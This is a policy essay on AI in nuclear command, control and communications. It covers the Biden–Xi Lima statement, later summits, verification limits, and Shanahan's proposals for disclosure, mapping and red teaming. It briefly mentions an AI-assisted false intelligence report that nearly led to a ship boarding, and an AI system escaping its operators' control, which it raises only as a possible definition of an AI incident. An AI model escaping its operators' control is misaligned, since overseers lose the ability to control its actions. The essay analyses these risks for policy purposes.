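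Headlines differ on how much AI was responsible. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the information to AI, whereas The Straits Times describes an analyst who mistook the cargo for nuclear components. If an analyst made the mistake with AI's help, the case fits Shanahan's warning about assessments especially well, since a person was involved throughout and the false report still reached the forces that would act on it. The title of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, overstates what happened, because boarding a ship is not war and nobody is known to have considered using nuclear weapons. But a boarding could have begun a crisis between two nuclear powers, whose leaders would then have had to make decisions in a confrontation that started with an error.

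### Whether states intend to put AI in NC3

In 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly in its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. This is hard to accept without qualification, because the same article quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept authority and accountability. Cotton had described a similar vision for the nuclear enterprise in late 2024, according to the introduction to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*.

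Other officers have been more explicit about using AI in NC3 while leaving the final decision to a human. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* quotes a speaker, Rose, who acknowledged the risks of integrating AI into NC3 but hoped that testing and oversight would eventually produce systems that work as intended. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force said the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

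Shanahan's statement is defensible if "directly" means giving AI a formal part in the decision itself, but not if it covers AI anywhere in the systems that inform the president or carry his orders. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as already underway. Shanahan had expected AI to enter NC3 within a decade, and in his 2026 remarks he spoke of how quickly it would spread through the nuclear enterprise.

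### The case for decision support

The Federation of American Scientists notes that better software could sort satellite and radar data faster and give leaders more time. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) points out that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. If officers needed five minutes instead of ten to assess an attack, the president would have five more minutes to think.

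Whether he got those minutes would depend on how the military used them. Cotton's promise to accelerate decision-making could mean preparing faster so that the decision itself is unhurried, or it could mean deciding faster. Shanahan quotes Cotton as an example of a clear commitment to human control, but also argues that greatly shortening nuclear decision times would probably do more harm than good.

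Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to use AI to predict how an adversary would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines the United States considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several. Peters concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people.

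Peters quotes Shanahan in support of keeping the launch decision human, but drops the opening words "Scholars have argued". Without them, Shanahan appears to be predicting that AI in nuclear command will be destabilizing, when he was reporting the scholars' view. The misquotation matters little to the rest of the argument, because Shanahan himself says that the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

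Peters's conclusion is conditional, and the condition would be hard to check. Planners could test a model's forecasts on ordinary diplomatic and military events, and good results would be some reason to trust it. But there is no record of nuclear responses to strikes on Chinese bases, so nobody could tell whether the 2 percent should have been 0.2 or 20. A precise figure may look better founded than an adviser's hunch when it is not. Peters also cites the King's College wargames as a reason to keep AI away from the decision, but does not consider whether the same tendency to escalate might distort a model's forecasts of what China would do. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) raise the separate concern that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

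Refusing all such help also has drawbacks, as Shanahan recognizes when he warns about gut instinct. He expects experts to work with AI for the foreseeable future, and he sees clear value and little risk in many uses, including warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also identifies opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgment come first. Shanahan and Peters therefore disagree more about how much the military must find out before relying on AI than about whether AI should ever inform nuclear planning.

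### Disclosure, testing and prohibitions

At a minimum, Shanahan wants national security leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. In the invented case, the adviser would then learn that a language model wrote the summary, but not that the vision model had mislabeled the trucks, because the vision model is not generative AI. Disclosure would also fail if somebody copied the summary into another document without saying where it came from.

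He therefore wants the military to map how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence nuclear decisions, including the most likely and most dangerous routes, and to share the results with senior civilian and military leaders. Such a map could show that the satellite and drone sightings came from one model. Officials would have to make it in advance, because a crisis may leave no time to trace these links, and update it as the software changed. This would be a huge task, and the Pentagon was starting from very little. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh in 2025 that, as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI in NC3.

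Shanahan also calls for rigorous red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as an adversary would. In the invented case, a red team could plant the water trucks in an exercise and see how far the false report spread. Outside experts from companies and universities would support the studies, which would also examine how people and machines work together. The military would need to be able to step in quickly when a system went wrong. Where the combined effects of AI could lead to a mistaken launch, he would accept outright bans, but he does not say how much risk would justify one or who would decide.

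## The Biden–Xi statement and what it leaves unsettled

Disclosure rules and red teams protect only the country that adopts them. An American president also has to worry about how China or Russia might use AI, and about what they think the United States is doing with it. President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping addressed a small part of that problem when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House readout, which Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...".

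A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting, so neither country took on a legal duty. But Beijing's readout included the same commitment, and reaching that point took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to a May 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). Scharre and Depp call the statement "modest progress" in War on the Rocks.

### What the sentence covers

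The Lima sentence covers only one of the five functions of NC2, decision-making, and only the final choice within it. Missile warning, intelligence and decision support all fall outside it. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) that Biden and Xi addressed the problem most people think of first, leaders handing their judgment to a machine. Four days before the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had warned that existing initiatives did not deal adequately with AI decision support, and the statement did not fill that gap. In the invented case of the water trucks, the president would comply fully with the statement because he alone makes the decision, even though he bases it on a false report.

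Biden and Xi also left "human control" undefined. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that their system complies, because the president approves every response in advance. Russia could say the same of Perimeter if it joined the pledge, because a person has to switch the system on. The statement does not clearly require a person to judge the particular attack before any weapon is launched, a rule that both systems would break.

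Shanahan has described the Biden–Xi agreement in broader terms than the statement itself. In 2025 he cited it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in "the authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch. Execution includes the work of launch crews, and a country that replaced them with software could still claim that a human had made the decision to use nuclear weapons. A photo caption in the same article attributes the broader position to Biden and Xi themselves. In September 2026 Shanahan came closer to the original, describing an agreement that humans should keep control over "nuclear-use decisions".

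### Earlier promises

Some earlier wording was stronger than the Lima statement's. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised, in a working paper submitted to the United Nations, to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers the warning and intelligence systems that worry Shanahan most. He points out that the paper does not mention AI, but a promise about all such actions would apply whatever technology a country used.

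The State Department put almost the same sentence in the original draft of its political declaration on responsible military use of AI, a set of voluntary practices for governments. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan cites this as evidence that the international consensus exists "in principle rather than in practice". The Trump administration had not rescinded the declaration when the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* appeared.

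In September 2024, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI whose points included the importance of human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence. China had already warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". The Seoul document covered much more than nuclear weapons, so China may have objected to another part of it. It may also have found it easier to accept a pledge limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

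Together, the 2022 paper and the Lima statement cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia are party to neither, and Russia probably still has a dead hand.

### Shanahan on norms and arms control

Shanahan called the Lima consensus "encouraging" and an "important beginning", but noted that it was nonbinding. He thought formal international agreements to keep AI from authorizing or executing launches were unlikely in the near term, and that it was unclear whether later administrations would follow through. According to a note to the 2025 article, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and accompanying executive orders did not address further AI talks with China.

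In 2019 Shanahan was wary of formal limits on AI. According to Breaking Defense, he told the Georgetown audience that he did not use the term "arms control" for AI and thought it unhelpful, because AI is largely a commercial technology. He was more interested in international rules and norms, "at least as a starting point". He also said that he did not see Russia or China testing AI as rigorously as the United States.

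His support for the Lima statement fits that position, since the statement is a norm, not a treaty. His reason for disliking the term is also much weaker here. A treaty limiting AI in general would have to deal with software that companies sell to hospitals and banks, whereas a ban on automated nuclear launch would restrict a handful of governments and no commercial product.

Even so, his emphasis has changed. In 2025 he wrote that states would become more likely to put AI directly into NC3 and formal NC2 procedures if no agreements or established norms restrained them. He also listed "arms control dialogues" among the places where governments might discuss the subject. He has not said that he now favors a treaty, but his doubts about one in 2025 were about whether governments would agree to it, not whether it would be a good idea.

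Shanahan wants talks at three levels, which diplomats call tracks. In Track 1, officials negotiate for their governments. In Track 1.5, officials, usually acting in a private capacity, meet with outside experts. Track 2 involves only people outside government. Shanahan has taken part in Track 2 meetings on AI with Chinese participants and discussed them on a DefenseScoop podcast, according to CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). Participants in such meetings can try out definitions and proposals without committing anyone, but their governments can ignore the results. Americans and Chinese also write on the subject together, as in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), which pairs an American and a Chinese perspective on which uses of AI in national security the two countries might accept.

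Shanahan also asks the leaders of nuclear-armed states to declare publicly that human oversight and control are necessary in "all aspects" of deploying and using nuclear weapons. Such a declaration would go well beyond the Lima statement. It would also be hard to reconcile with some existing automation, such as software that composes a launch message, unless leaders explained what kind of oversight they meant.

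### What an unverified promise is worth

An obvious objection to the Lima statement is that it required neither country to give up anything it wanted, if AI Frontiers is right that no government is likely to delegate a launch decision to AI anyway.

A promise that almost any government would make also reveals little about its plans. Suppose American analysts put the chance that China plans to automate its launches at 5 percent. Suppose also that a government without such a plan would certainly make the promise, and a government with one would make it 80 percent of the time. The promise should lower the analysts' estimate only to about 4 percent. If inspectors could also catch nine out of ten violators, an inspection that found no violation would lower it further, to about 0.4 percent.

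No such inspection exists, and one would be very hard to design. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but human control depends on software and procedures. Inspectors would have to examine the code of a rival's command system, which might show them how to attack it. The rival could also install a different version after they left. Even if inspectors found an officer at every console, they might not know whether those officers would ever question the computer's output.

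Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the statement as a first step toward more work with China on nuclear risk and AI. Another defense follows from Shanahan's view that the perception that a state is considering less human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilizing, even if it is false. A public promise can ease that fear a little, even if the promise is easy to make. It also gives officials in either country something to cite against a colleague who proposes a dead hand, and it gives diplomats a reason to ask how the other side keeps humans in control of its launch decisions. Most of these benefits depend on someone following up.

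Some skeptics oppose going further. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that China favors arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat (NIPP, 2026). According to the article, American law would make the United States more or less obey the rules, while the Communist Party would ensure that China did not. This argument is about AI in general and applies poorly to the Lima promise. If China secretly automated its launches, it would take on a risk of accidental war that the United States does not want for itself. Secrecy would also prevent the automation from making China's threats more credible.

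The objection is much stronger against limits on AI in intelligence or decision support, where a country that cheated might gain a real advantage in speed or knowledge. The indirect risks Shanahan describes come from those uses. An agreement that addressed those risks would have to restrict tools that both militaries value, and neither could easily check that the other had complied.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

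When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. According to the CNAS commentary, they did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by May 2026. The commentary urged Trump to reaffirm the 2024 commitment at his coming summit in Beijing. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) similarly suggested that the two leaders could tell each other how they saw the escalation risks of AI, though it predicted no progress on the size of China's arsenal.

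In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote is consistent with the Lima statement, since a government can keep humans in control of its launch decisions and still reject other countries' terms for doing so. But it showed that the broad consensus Shanahan described had not produced a common text.

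In July 2026, participants in a Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war issued an appeal called the Rome Declaration. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, publicized it in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. An appeal from laureates and experts can put pressure on governments but does not bind them.

On September 11, 2026, Shanahan called the Lima agreement "an important starting point" and hoped the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would begin "the harder work" of turning the principle into concrete measures to reduce risk. Xi arrived in Washington less than two weeks later. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a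 memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but nothing on the list concerns AI in nuclear weapons.

Lonergan notes that the new dialogue and channel have no enforcement or verification. She would judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. By that standard, the summit gave Shanahan part of what he wanted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was less hopeful about next steps. She told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult to "take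 aggressive action together".

The White House did not define an AI incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The false report earlier that year about a Chinese ship, which nearly led American forces to board it, shows why the definition matters. If an incident means only an AI system escaping its operators' control, that episode would not count, because people were involved throughout. Even under a wider definition, American officers would have had to realize that AI had contributed to the error and then tell Beijing that they were tracking the ship.

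Washington has also limited what the talks can lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war, and a nuclear strike would plainly be a major military action. But its requirement is weaker, because a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him to is involved in the decision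 without controlling it.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article mentions no agreement on military decisions. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, but the more specific Shenzhen commitment comes from an American official's television interview. On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen commitment would work.

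### Making human control operational

Arms control advocates want to move from the principle to procedures. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean little in a world of advanced AI unless security agreements contain operational safeguards. Nuclear-armed states could, for example, report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and accept independent audits.

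Regular reports would address Shanahan's complaint that nobody has mapped these tools, because a government would have to find the software before reporting on it. But governments could leave out whatever they wanted to hide, and audits would run into the same secrecy as inspections. The United States and China could start by stating publicly whether an order that a leader gives before an attack counts as human control, which would reveal no secrets. If both said no, the Lima statement would rule out the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but it would still allow a president to decide based on a summary that no person had checked.
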